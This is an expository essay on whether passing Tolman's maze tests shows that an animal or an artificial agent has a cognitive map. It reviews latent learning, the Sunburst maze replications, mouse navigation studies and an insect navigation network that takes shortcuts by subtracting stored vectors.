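# Does passing Tolman's navigation tests require a cognitive map?

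## Tolman's tests and the meanings of "cognitive map"

A cognitive map is an internal representation of places and the relations between them that does not depend on the agent's current location. An agent is anything that takes in information, learns and acts, such as a rat, a robot or a computer program. The American psychologist Edward C. Tolman (1886–1959) popularised the phrase in his 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which discussed two decades of maze experiments, many of them from his laboratory at Berkeley. Rats in these experiments benefited from having explored mazes without reward, found ways around blocked routes and took direct paths they had never run. Tolman argued that no chain of trained reactions would produce such behaviour, and that the rats had built something like a map of the maze. A Tolman-style test is a test of any of these three abilities, used as evidence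 of a cognitive map.

The argument now extends beyond research on rats. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* (Linton, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers in computer vision, animal navigation and human vision who ask much the same question: does an agent need an accurate model of its surroundings to move about competently, or can it manage with a partial, distorted or even inconsistent one, or with none? Some of these agents are artificial neural networks, programs that acquire their behaviour through training rather than from hand-written rules. If passing Tolman's tests shows that a rat has a map, it should show the same of a network. So if a network can pass without a map, passing is not enough to show that a rat has one.

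### The theory Tolman was arguing against

Stimulus-response theory explained maze learning by habits. A hungry rat sees a junction (the stimulus), turns right (the response) and soon afterwards eats. Eating reduces the hunger, and this strengthens the connection between the sight of that junction and the right turn. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of the dispute, credits Clark L. Hull with perhaps the most complete version of the theory. Hull gave the name "habit strength" to the power of a stimulus to call up a response, and he calculated an animal's readiness to make the response from its habit strength and its drive, for instance its hunger:

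readiness to respond = habit strength × drive

On this account, a trained rat runs the maze by following a series of habits and doesn't need to represent where the food is. Hull recommended thinking of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot" to avoid attributing human thoughts to it.

Some stimulus-response theorists did not give need reduction this role and held that a connection grows stronger simply because the stimulus occurs together with the correct response more often than with any wrong one. This difference matters for the first of Tolman's tests, which concerns the role of reward.

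### Latent learning

Latent learning is learning without reward that shows in behaviour once a reward appears. Hugh Blodgett, who took his doctorate under Tolman, introduced the term and published the first experiment in 1929. He ran three groups of rats through a six-unit alley maze and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. The control group found food in the goal box after every daily run. A second group found no food there until the seventh day, and until then ate in the home cage some two hours after each run. A third group first found food in the box on the third day. The unrewarded rats' errors hardly fell while the box stayed empty, then fell steeply in the days just after they first found food.

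Tolman and his student C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from the eleventh day onward. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors over the seventeen days. Those that never found any also improved slightly, as the error curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* show. On day 12, in their first run after finding food, the rats in the third group did as well as those that had always found it, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

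The speed of this change was a problem for the simple habit theory. If every reward adds a little to the habits that led up to it, a single reward should have brought the switched rats to about the control group's level on day 2, when that group had also had one reward. Instead, they reached a level for which the control group had needed eleven rewards. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reward influences performance rather than learning, making an animal more likely to display what it has already learned.

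How much follows is another matter. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, went through 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found, among the errors that persist in them, the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The "unrewarded" rats did get something at the end of each run, since the experimenter took them out of the maze and back to the home cage, and their slight improvement fits with a slight reward. Hull's later theory could make use of this. It multiplied in a further term, incentive, which depends on the size of the reward:

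readiness to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that many mildly rewarded runs have left a rat with a habit strength of 0.5 for the true path and 0.3 for a blind alley, with drive fixed at 1. At an incentive of 0.1, the two tendencies differ by 0.02, which random variation from run to run would hide. Food raises the incentive to 1, the difference becomes 0.2, and the errors drop overnight. This explanation requires that mild rewards build habits about as fast as food does, which Hull's later theory allowed. A sudden improvement therefore refutes only the version of habit theory in which food has to stamp in each turn. The result was even less of a problem for a theorist who never thought reward necessary for learning, though he still had to explain why the learning didn't show until the food came.

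Tolman thought the best demonstration came from Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa. Spence was not an ally of Tolman's, and *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes him as perhaps the most prominent stimulus-response psychologist in animal learning. Spence and Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days, rats that had already eaten and drunk their fill made two runs a day to each side. They then made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left.

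Neither side had been more rewarding in training, so a preference for one turn cannot explain the split. Tolman credited the rats with a cognitive map that placed the food on the left and the water on the right. But a map with that content is a list of two entries, each pairing a turn with an outcome, and it contains no distances or layout. The experiment does not settle whether such a list counts as a cognitive map.

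### Detours and shortcuts

A detour test asks whether an animal can reach a goal by another route after the experimenter blocks the usual one. Tolman and Honzik also published the best-known version in 1930. Their elevated maze had a short, a medium and a long path to the food. The short and medium paths joined before the food box and shared their last stretch, which the long path bypassed. Rats first learned to back out and take the medium path when a block stood early on the short one. In the test, the block stood in the shared stretch and closed both the short and medium paths.

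Habit theory predicts that a rat that runs into the block and returns to the choice point should fall back on its next-strongest habit, the middle path, and run into the same block again. A rat that knows which stretches connect to which should go straight to the long path, and most of the rats did. Tolman and Honzik called this "insight". Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, found a rich literature from that decade on insight, reasoning and spatial cognition in animals, so the topic was less unusual than the standard story of behaviourism's dominance suggests.

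A shortcut is a direct path between two places that the agent has never travelled before. In 1929, Karl Lashley mentioned in passing that a couple of his rats, having learned an alley maze, pushed back the cover near the start, climbed out, ran straight across the top and climbed down at the goal box. To test for shortcuts deliberately, experimenters block the path a rat knows and give it new ones. A rat that has only associations between actions and rewards should take the new path most like the old one, as Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains, while a rat with a map should take the path that points at the food. Tolman and two colleagues reported in 1946 that rats took the path pointing at the food, but several later studies failed to replicate this finding, according to Kim in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*.

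Tolman's tests require different amounts of knowledge. The Y-maze requires two pairings of a turn with an outcome. The detour requires a record of connections, roughly like an underground railway diagram, in which the lengths and angles of the lines can all be wrong. Only the shortcut seems to require distances and directions, or something that can stand in for them. Tolman recognized part of this. He contrasted narrow "strip maps", which hold a single path from the animal's position to the goal, with "comprehensive maps" of a wider area, and he granted that one cannot tell from latent learning how wide a map is. To judge width, he relied on experiments in which the surroundings change after training.

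### Three senses of "cognitive map"

The philosopher Michael Rescorla distinguishes a trivial, a loose and a strict sense of "cognitive map". In the trivial sense, a cognitive map is whatever mechanism lets an animal navigate. In the loose sense, it is any mental representation of spatial relations. In the strict sense, it is a mental representation structured like a paper map, with markers whose arrangement mirrors that of the things they stand for.

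The loose sense covers representations that preserve different amounts of spatial information. A representation may record only connections. An affine representation keeps parallel lines parallel but does not preserve lengths or angles, while a Euclidean one preserves true distances and angles. According to Linton and colleagues, computer-vision researchers found in the 1990s that many tasks need only an affine representation.

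John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in their 1978 book that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain, holds a Euclidean map of an animal's environment, in a frame of reference that stays fixed as the animal moves. This is close to the strict sense of "cognitive map", and most present-day talk of cognitive maps in neuroscience comes from it. Many robots uncontroversially have this kind of map. They use simultaneous localisation and mapping, a family of methods by which a robot builds a map of its environment while working out its own position on it. The map is commonly a store of landmarks with x, y and z coordinates. Engineers know the robot has a map because they programmed it to build one, so they do not need to infer the map from its behaviour.

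It now seems less certain that brains contain such an orderly map. Recordings from single neurons of rodents in small, simple enclosures suggested a map that preserves distances and directions. But results from larger and more complicated spaces point to a mosaic of fragments at several scales, sometimes overlapping, with some preserving distances and directions better than others. On a street map, fixing a church's position relative to the station also fixes its position relative to everything else on the map. Separate fragments don't guarantee this and can even contradict one another, though they can still serve an animal well.

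Tolman wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain", and most readers have taken him literally. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks they are wrong. He reads the map as a metaphor, and at times an actual diagram, for the causes of behaviour that a psychologist can describe without physiology. He points out that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the rest of his career and went on calling his theoretical concepts mere aids to thinking. O'Keefe and Nadel, whom Delmore quotes, also thought that Tolman's maps were good metaphors and that he did not mean them as things existing in the brain. The words "in the rat's brain" are evidence against this reading, although "something like" weakens that evidence. Researchers have long made the inference from behaviour to map independently of Tolman, and its soundness does not depend on what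 he meant by a map.

From here on, "cognitive map" without a qualifier means, as at the start, an internal representation of places and their relations that does not depend on the agent's current location. This is a version of the loose sense. It requires more than a list of turns and outcomes but does not specify the representation's accuracy or format.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the inference is short:

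1. The agent passes Tolman-style tests.
2. Nothing without a cognitive map could pass them.
3. So the agent has a cognitive map.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Experiments can test the first premise, though they are open to the usual experimental errors. Nearly all the philosophical questions are about the second. Delmore quotes Rescorla as crediting Tolman with discovering behaviours that "only a representational approach could explain", which is a premise of this kind.

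In the trivial sense of "map", premise 2 is true by definition, since anything that passes a navigation test has some mechanism for passing it. But Hull's string of habits would then count as a cognitive map, so the conclusion would give Hull nothing to object to. In the strict sense the conclusion is substantive, but premise 2 has to rule out every agent that stores the same facts in another form. For example, a list of the distance and direction from each place to every other place supports the same detours and shortcuts as a street map, but is not structured like one. An agent with the list would behave like an agent with the street map, so it is hard to see how behaviour alone could favour the street map. The loose sense is therefore the one worth debating.

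The answer there depends on what "could" and "must" mean. Someone who says that an agent that passes *must* have a map may mean that passing without one is logically impossible. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that claim. An enormous table could list the next move for every possible history of sights and movements up to some length. If its entries happened to be right, the table would pass every test of that length, even though nobody had put a representation of places into it. No real rat works like this, but a claim about logical necessity has to hold in every conceivable case.

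More often, "require" means that a cognitive map is the best available explanation of the behaviour. This reading fits Tolman best, because he was arguing against theories that people actually held. The inference to a map is not weakened by imaginary lookup tables, but it is weakened by a rival theory that predicts the same behaviour with less machinery, or with machinery the animal is already known to have. Its strength therefore depends on which rivals are considered, and an argument that refuted the habit theory of the 1940s does not necessarily rule out theories that nobody had yet thought of.

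Several such rivals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. In the terms that Linton and colleagues use, a model-free learner learns a direct mapping from its inputs to the actions that maximise reward. The DeepMind network that reached human-level scores at Atari games in 2015 was of this type. It learned which button to press given the pixels on the screen. A model-based learner also learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its possible actions. The model-free learner clearly resembles Hull's account of learning, and the model-based learner Tolman's, but a model in this sense need not be a map in the strict sense. It may consist only of entries of the form "in this state, this action leads to that state". Other methods fall between the two. One is the successor representation,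 a table of how often each state can be expected to follow each other state, with later visits counting for less.

Research on navigation itself suggests further rival explanations. *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023) stresses that an agent can often solve the same navigation task in several ways, and lists five elementary strategies. The agent can head for something visible at the goal, move at a fixed angle to a local signal such as a slope or a smell, follow a trail or a wall, travel a remembered distance in a remembered direction, or steer by how a set of landmarks looks from the goal. The remembered distance and direction may come from path integration, which means summing one's own movements to keep track of distance and direction from a starting point. An animal that wanders out along a crooked route and then walks straight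 home has taken a shortcut by the definition above, but it may have stored only a single vector.

Experiments have shown that rats can produce the same behaviour in two different ways. Blodgett and a colleague trained rats in a cross-shaped maze, always from the same starting arm to food in the same goal arm, with a reflective disc just outside the maze as the only landmark. A rat could reach the food by making the same body turn every time or by using the disc, and the two strategies looked identical until the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Goodman concludes from many such maze studies that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional state. Even the rats that followed the disc did not show that they had a map, because steering by one visible object requires no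 stored layout.

On the last reading of "must", premise 2 is a mathematical theorem: given certain assumptions about the environment and how well the agent performs, the agent must contain certain information. A rival explanation can't overturn a valid proof, but one can still ask whether real agents satisfy its assumptions and whether the information it guarantees amounts to a map. An agent's world model, as the term is used here, is information in the agent from which the effects of its actions on its environment can be predicted. An agent could have such information without having a separate part that represents places.

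### Looking inside the agent

If behaviour does not settle the matter, the next step is to look for an internal representation, which is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour by standing for it. Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, also requires that the system itself be able to detect the error. When a mousetrap closes on a finger, its owner can recognise the mistake, but nothing in the trap registers that the finger was not a mouse. Rats, he argues, meet the standard when they evaluate possible routes in advance, since what they anticipate can turn out false and they can find that out for themselves. On either definition, a state does not represent the animal's position merely by varying with it.

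This matters for decoding, also called probing, which is the most common way of searching for maps in brains and networks. A researcher records an agent's internal states and its true position, then trains a separate program to recover the position from the states. Success proves that the states contain the information, but not that the agent extracts it. A sufficiently powerful decoder may do much of the computation itself. Position may also leave traces in states that serve some other purpose, much as someone could work out a driver's route from the fuel gauge and the clock without the gauge being a map. The evidence can also be weak. Linton and colleagues describe a navigation network whose designers called it map-less but credited it with implicit knowledge of the environment. When other researchers examined its internal states, they found only a weak correlation between the distance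 separating two states and the distance separating the corresponding places.

Researchers can go further by changing an internal state and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Coarse interventions, such as damaging or silencing a brain region, can show that a behaviour depends on that region. Goodman reports strong evidence that learning to go to a place relies mainly on the hippocampus, while learning to make a turn relies mainly on the dorsolateral striatum. But such experiments don't show what the states of the hippocampus represent. A finer intervention takes the state that a decoder reads as one location and alters it so that it reads as another. If the agent navigates by that state, it should then set off in the direction that would be right from the second location, rather than from where it actually is.

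## The Sunburst maze and its replications

The shortcut is the most demanding of Tolman's tests. The best-known evidence that rats can pass it comes from *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946). Psychologists call the apparatus the Sunburst maze, after the fan of paths the rats faced on the last day.

### The experiment of 1946

The training maze consisted of narrow raised paths leading to and from a round table three feet across. A rat started on a short path, crossed the table and entered a walled alley on the far side. From there the route turned left, then right, then right again onto a straight five-foot path with a food box at the end. A 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the food box pointed back down this path and was the only light in the room. The 56 rats, all female, learned the route in stages, and by the end of the fourth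 day each had run all of it five times.

On the fifth day the experimenters removed the food box and everything beyond the alley, and blocked the alley's far end. They fixed 18 new paths around the table, ten degrees apart. Path 1 pointed 90 degrees to the right of the alley, and Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. The first twelve paths were six feet long, but the room only had space for two-foot paths in the six positions furthest to the left. Each rat had a single trial of up to six minutes. Its choice was the first long path it ran to the end, and a rat that picked a two-foot path could choose again.

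Three rats never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6, the shortcut, and nine (17%) took path 1, which is the easternmost path if the alley points north. Random choice among the twelve long paths would have put four or five rats on each. Only five rats took path 5 or path 7, the paths on either side of the shortcut, and only 9% took one of the two long paths closest to the old route.

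Tolman and his co-authors had defined "this rat expects food at that place" beforehand to mean that, when a block closes the practised path and other paths are open, the rat runs down the one that points at the place. By this definition, the 19 rats expected food at the old spot, whatever went on inside them. In their discussion, however, the authors also credited the rats with knowing where the food lay in relation to the whole environment. That claim, which Tolman's 1948 article turned into one about maps, doesn't follow from the definition alone. It also requires the premise that the rats could have chosen path 6 only if they had such knowledge.

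The result is unlikely to come from the way the choices were scored. The rats explored for three and a half minutes on average before committing to a path, which makes the scoring look lenient, but every rat that went more than two feet down a long path carried on to the end, so a stricter rule would have recorded much the same choices. The scoring also excluded the short arms, which left more paths on the food's side of the table than on the other. Eight rats first took a short arm, and four of these later chose path 1. Even if the other four all went on to path 6, 15 rats would still have chosen it first, over three times the chance figure.

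The lamp is more of a problem because it stood almost where the food had been, so a rat that had only learned to run towards the light might also end up on path 6. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light now reached the rat at an angle of 50 degrees instead of head-on. If that was close enough to the training view to attract a rat, paths 5 and 7, at 40 and 60 degrees, should have been popular too, and they weren't. They thought the rats used the lamp as a landmark to judge their own position. The obvious test was to repeat the experiment with the lamp moved.

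### What happened when others tried it

In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) compiled 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. For each experiment, they calculated how often subjects choosing at random would take each path, then recorded which kind of path, if any, the subjects took more often than expected by chance.

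| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the training path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no notable feature | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path marked out by a light | 6% |

The 17% is, if anything, too high, because Duvelle and Grieves counted a tie between the shortcut and another kind of path as a shortcut. It is still above chance, since with their threshold random choices would make the shortcut the winner in at most about one experiment in forty. Subjects do sometimes favour the shortcut, then, but the positive cases are an odd mix. Apart from the original, they include a group of four blind rats, an experiment in which the shortcut was also one of the paths next to the old route, and some groups of people who could use a light as a guide. None of the six studies in the twenty years after 1946 reproduced the result.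 Psychologists have rarely cited the failures. By May 2025, half of the twelve replications had fewer than ten citations each, compared with 4,284 for Tolman's 1948 article.

It remains unclear why the first experiment came out so differently. Its rats came from strains that another psychologist had bred for good or bad maze running, and they had just spent 18 days in a different maze. No later experimenter used exactly these strains, but Ritchie, Tolman's co-author, used a closely related one in 1948 and found no preference for the shortcut. Two other teams closely copied the apparatus and training schedule and also found no preference. Duvelle and Grieves also suggest that the rats may have used a cue that nobody reported. About a year after the Sunburst experiment, Ritchie discovered that rats in another maze in Tolman's laboratory were navigating by the position of their home cages in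 the room.

The lamp is a poor explanation as well. When the two teams moved it between training and test, their rats did not follow it. In a circular version of the maze from 1948, one path led straight to both the food's location and the light, but most rats chose paths beside the old route, which pointed the opposite way. These results make it less likely that Tolman's rats were running toward the lamp, but they don't rule it out, because the later rats, unlike Tolman's, weren't taking shortcuts.

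Rats usually chose a path next to the blocked one, roughly as habit theory predicts. A rat with a map might do the same, hoping to rejoin the familiar route beyond the block. A rat with that aim should prefer whichever neighbouring path is more likely to meet the old route, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments. Untrained rats also favour the neighbouring paths, however, so the shape of the maze probably accounts for some of the effect. Rats may choose the outermost paths because they like to keep to edges or, in some mazes, because those paths were the darkest. Many rats may have been frightened, since 53% made no choice in one experiment.

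### Evidence from the brain

If rats need a map in the hippocampus to take a shortcut in this maze, damage there should stop them from taking it. Harley tested this in 1979 with a smaller maze. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training spread their choices evenly over the arms, while those whose hippocampus was damaged afterward still chose the shortcut more often than chance. On its face, this suggests that rats need the hippocampus to build the map but not to use it.

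Harley's shortcut, however, was one of the two arms next to the training path. In her first experiment 12 of 17 undamaged rats took it, but in the second only 15 of 34 did, and most of the others took the arm on the other side of the training path. Harley also mentioned that more than 90% of 126 undamaged rats chose one of these two arms. The damage may therefore have disrupted a preference for arms near the familiar one, and such a preference requires no map.

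In a 2004 study, Muir and Taube made the only recordings of single neurons in a Sunburst maze. They recorded head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. In 16 test sessions, the four rats chose the shortcut first only once, although chance predicts two such choices. The rats averaged 5.5 wrong choices each, yet the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test. The rats therefore chose wrongly even though their sense of direction, at least as these cells reflect it, was working.

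Duvelle and Grieves take this as evidence that success in the maze does not come from a stable sense of direction. It is weaker evidence about cognitive maps, because a sense of direction is only one of the things an animal needs to use a map. Place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, are better candidates for the map itself, but nobody seems to have recorded them in this maze. They often change their firing patterns when the shape of an enclosure changes, and the Sunburst test changes the shape drastically.

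### People in a virtual maze

In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) rebuilt the Sunburst maze in virtual reality and had 60 people search it for a packet of crisps. After seven runs along the training route, the participants found it blocked and 18 new corridors open. A third of them had a light above the goal throughout, and another third had only even, ambient lighting. For the rest, the light was above the goal during training and on the opposite side during the test.

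With a fixed light, the median choice was within five degrees of the goal's direction. With ambient lighting, it was a corridor beside the old route, 30 degrees off. It was the same corridor for the people whose light had moved, so they were not just walking towards the light. (In a later virtual replication that Duvelle and Grieves include, many people did follow a light that had moved.)

Wilson and Wilson then asked everyone to point to the goal from the middle of the training maze, and afterwards to draw a plan. The three groups pointed about equally well, with average errors of 26 to 33 degrees, and the typical drawing had the corridors in the right arrangement. But people who drew better plans did not choose better corridors or point more accurately. Wilson and Wilson conclude that participants worked out the plan only when asked for it and had not used it to choose a corridor.

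Alternatively, they may have used a map that was slightly wrong. When pointing, the people with ambient lighting missed by 32 degrees on average, which is about the angle between the corridor they chose most often and the correct one. The most common mistake in the drawings was to make the last corridor too short, which shifts the goal towards the old route. Individuals' drawings did not correlate with their choices, which counts against this explanation, though one rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure of a map. Either way, people who knew enough to draw the layout did not take the shortcut, so an agent can fail the Sunburst test and still have the information that the test is supposed to detect.

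### Bennett's three rival explanations

Bennett (1996) argues in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?* that when an animal takes the shortcut, researchers must rule out three simpler explanations before crediting it with a map.

One alternative explanation for a shortcut is that the animal had already travelled the path when nobody was watching. To exclude this, the experimenter needs a record of all the animal's movements before the test, which is very slow to collect for wild animals and sometimes impossible to get. In a laboratory, the experimenter can wait until the day of the test to add the new paths, as Tolman did. But this makes the maze unfamiliar, and rats in an unfamiliar maze explore or freeze instead of heading for food.

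The rats could also have found the right direction by path integration, which means keeping a running sum of their own movements and requires no memory of landmarks. Experimenters can control for this by making the sum useless, for example by carrying the animal to the starting point in a closed box. The Sunburst experiment had no such control. By the dimensions in the 1946 article, the food lay 54 inches ahead of the table's centre and 42 inches to the right, a heading of about 38 degrees, and path 6 was at 40 degrees. But Duvelle and Grieves point out that a running sum accumulates errors, so rats relying on one should also have chosen the neighbouring paths, which Tolman's rats avoided.

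The remaining alternative explanation is that the animal recognises something familiar near the goal from a new angle, walks towards it, and then finds the goal in its usual way. To test this, the experimenter has to make sure that the animal can't perceive any familiar object near the goal from where it starts, or else move the object and see whether the animal follows. James Gould's famous 1986 report that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites, when they had only ever flown to each from the hive, is open to this objection. Several groups later either failed to repeat the finding or repeated it only when prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. Bennett makes the same objection to an experiment in which chimpanzees watched someone hide food around an enclosure and later collected it by routes of their own. The chimpanzees knew the enclosure, so they could have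 walked from one familiar sight to the next.

Bennett reviewed claims of cognitive maps in insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans and found none that ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks. He recommended giving up the term "cognitive map". That goes further than his evidence, which shows that no shortcut had yet established that an animal had a map, though the animals may have had one. The recommendation also depends on his definition of a map as a memory of landmarks powerful enough to allow new shortcuts. Someone who counts any stored spatial relations as a map has less reason to accept it.

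### Mice that remember the edge of a wall

Running to a shelter is a more natural test for mice, since they need no training and have a strong reason to take the quickest route. *Experiments challenge cognitive-map hypothesis in mice* (Yirka, 2021) describes a study by Philip Shamash and colleagues in London. A sudden noise startled the mice whenever they entered one part of a cage, and they ran straight to a shelter on the other side. The researchers then put a wall between that area and the shelter. At first the mice ran along the wall until they found the end, but after that they ran directly to its edge as soon as they heard the noise.

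When the researchers removed the wall, the mice kept running to where its edge had been, even after a chance to look around. They had apparently memorised the edge as a subgoal, a place to run to before heading for the shelter. A memorised subgoal is enough to produce an efficient detour that looks planned on a map, and it would also explain the mice's error. An out-of-date map that still showed the wall would produce the same error, although the chance to look around makes that less likely.

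In a follow-up, *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) investigated how mice acquire these waypoints. They stimulated the mice's brains during exploration to interrupt particular movements. Mice that were stopped from running towards the obstacle's edges never learned the subgoals, whereas interrupting various other movements made no difference. The mice therefore had to run towards the wall's edges, as well as see the wall, to learn the subgoals. The researchers nevertheless conclude that mice fit subgoals into a "hierarchical cognitive map", and their simulated agents matched the mice only when the agents had some representation of the regions of the arena. A record of which waypoint leads to which region relates places to one another, so it may count as a map in the loose sense.

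Mice also learn quickly which routes are open. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice that had explored an arena for about ten minutes took one of two open side paths in 82% of escapes when the direct path was a dead end. When the direct path was open, they took it in 60% of escapes. The mice had been free to try the routes beforehand, so this is evidence that they remembered routes well, not that they could work out a shortcut.

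### The best case for a shortcut

Defenders of cognitive maps can accept nearly all of this, as Duvelle and Grieves do. They regard the Sunburst maze as a bad test and say that the wider theory rests on many other behavioural and neural findings. Their criticism of the maze has some merit, because a bare, dim room with one lamp is the sort of place that encourages rats to rely on habitual turns. But if a rat with a map can easily fail the test and a rat without one can pass it, then Tolman's original result was never strong support for maps either. Duvelle and Grieves also cite many studies suggesting that animals generally do not take a truly new shortcut until they have had some experience of the route.

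*Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* (Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest recent evidence for a cognitive map. The researchers hid food in one of a hundred holes in the floor of a round arena 120 centimetres across, with pictures on the wall as landmarks. They washed and rotated the floor between trials so that scent trails would not help. Mice that came in by a different door each time never learned where the food was, even though it was always nearest the same picture. Mice that always used the same door learned well, and their paths fell from 18 times the straight-line distance to the food on the first trial to 1.4 times by the fourteenth.

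The researchers then trained mice to find food at one site and later at a second, always starting from the same door. In a final trial without food, the mice went directly from the second site to the first, a route they had not practised. Bennett's landmark explanation fits this result less well than it fits the Sunburst maze result, because the mice seem to have ignored the pictures. But the mice could have used path integration, as Xu and colleagues think they did. A mouse that remembers the distance and direction from the door to each site can subtract one vector from the other to get the route between the sites.

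Whether that amounts to a map depends partly on how "map" is defined. Bennett treats path integration as an alternative to a map. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* instead describes a map as built from path integration and the animal's perception of the distance and direction of things around it. On this view, path integration supplies a coordinate system in which the animal records the positions of what it perceives. Two food sites with coordinates measured from a door would then form a very small map, and the animal would be using that map when it worked out the route between them.

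One control test shows how limited such a map would be. Xu and colleagues started trained mice from a different door, where they could still steer by the same pictures. The mice ran to the spot that was in the same direction and at the same distance from the new door as the food had been from the old one. They knew where the food was relative to their entrance, but not where it was in the room.

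## A model of insect navigation that takes shortcuts without a map

Mice that run straight from one food site to another may need only the distance and direction of each site from the door. Insects seem to do something similar with far smaller brains. A desert ant can wander more than ten thousand times its body length from the nest and then return to an inconspicuous hole in the ground. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) gave an artificial neural network abilities that experiments had already found in these ants, to test whether it would also do things they had not designed it to do, such as take new shortcuts. If it did, they reasoned, researchers could drop the more complex hypothesis that the insect has a cognitive map.

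Cruse and Wehner set every connection in the network themselves, so nobody has to infer its contents from its behaviour. They also switched its memories on and off by hand. The network therefore models how an insect uses what it has learned, but doesn't model the learning itself.

### The parts of the network

The path integrator keeps a current vector, which is the insect's distance and direction from the nest. When the insect finds food, the network stores a copy of this vector as the reference vector for that site. To guide a later trip there, the path integrator repeatedly performs one subtraction:

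direction to walk = reference vector − current vector

The difference points from the insect to the food and shrinks to zero when the insect arrives. For the trip home, the network sets the reference vector to zero, so the same subtraction gives the direction of the nest.

The insect stores landmarks in a bank of separate memories. For the nest and each of two food sites, A and B, it has a snapshot of three nearby signposts, which it matches to what it sees to find the exact spot. It also knows twelve route landmarks, three for each of four journeys (to A, from A, to B and from B). Each route landmark is paired with a compass direction, called a local vector, which the insect follows once it is close enough to recognise the landmark. The network does not store where these landmarks are or in what order the insect will meet them.

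A motivation network of eight units determines which memories can take effect. Six units form three pairs (outbound and inbound, forage and stay, site A and site B), and the units in each pair suppress each other, so only one stays active. A landmark memory has an effect only when the units for its food site and its direction of travel are both active. An insect on its way home from site A can therefore walk past a landmark from the outbound journey without turning. The other two units switch searching on and off.

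Several memories may still output directions at once, each with a strength. Lateral inhibition reduces each strength in proportion to the strengths of the others, which usually leaves one much stronger than the rest. Snapshots of the nest or food suppress route landmarks, but not the other way round. A route landmark's strength halves over ten steps and drops to zero after fifteen, so a newly recognised landmark overrides an older one. Any active landmark suppresses the path integrator completely. The network then adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, and the insect walks in the resulting direction at a constant speed.

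With the route landmarks switched off, the simulated insect walks straight to the chosen food site and straight back. With them on, it follows any relevant landmark it meets and returns to path integration if a local vector runs out before the next landmark appears. If it reaches the expected nest site and does not find the nest, it makes random turns. These carry it away and the path integrator steers it back, which produces a search centred on the expected site. The spread of ten simulated searches agreed well with that of real ants. Cruse and Wehner point out that they wrote no explicit search procedure, although they did set how strongly the random turns act at each distance and made their range grow with time.

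### A shortcut by subtraction

Suppose that the nest is at (0, 0), site A at (30, 40) and site B at (60, 0), and that the insect has visited each site only from the nest. It walks to A and finds no food there. The unit for site A weakens and the unit for site B takes over, while the insect remains in its outbound state. The path integrator now has B's reference vector to work with:

(60, 0) − (30, 40) = (30, −40)

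The insect sets off in that direction and reaches B after 50 units, along a path it has never travelled. The route it knows, through the nest, is 50 + 60 = 110 units. Halfway along the shortcut, its current vector is (45, 20) and the difference is (15, −20), which still points toward B but is half as long as at the start. At B the difference is zero. Once the insect has found food, the reference vector goes to zero, and the subtraction gives (−60, 0), which leads straight home.

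The (30, 40) in this calculation is the insect's running record of its own walk, not the stored vector for A, even though the numbers are the same. The current vector is the only one the network can subtract from another. The insect would take the same path even if it lost its memory of A at the moment it turned towards B.

Cruse and Wehner propose an experiment to distinguish their network from an agent with a map. An experimenter would catch an ant that knows both sites as it leaves the nest, and carry it to A. The ant's current vector would still be (0, 0), so the network predicts that when it finds no food and switches to B's vector, it will walk along (60, 0). In the example it would end up at (90, 40), 50 units from B. An agent that recognised A and subtracted A's stored vector from B's would take the correct path. The mice of Xu and colleagues made a mistake much like the network's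 when they entered the arena by a different door. However, an animal that failed this test might still have a map but trust its running sum more than what it sees.

### Whether the stored vectors form a map

Cruse and Wehner say that the network contains no cognitive map because each memory has access only to its own data, and no structure relates the sites to one another. They want to reserve the term for systems that can use a memory outside the context in which the animal acquired it, for instance by combining two stored vectors to find a new route. They also anticipate the objection that the final summing of directions is the "central control room" in which Tolman placed his map. They think the summing occurs only because the insect has a single motor system, on which all its memories have to act.

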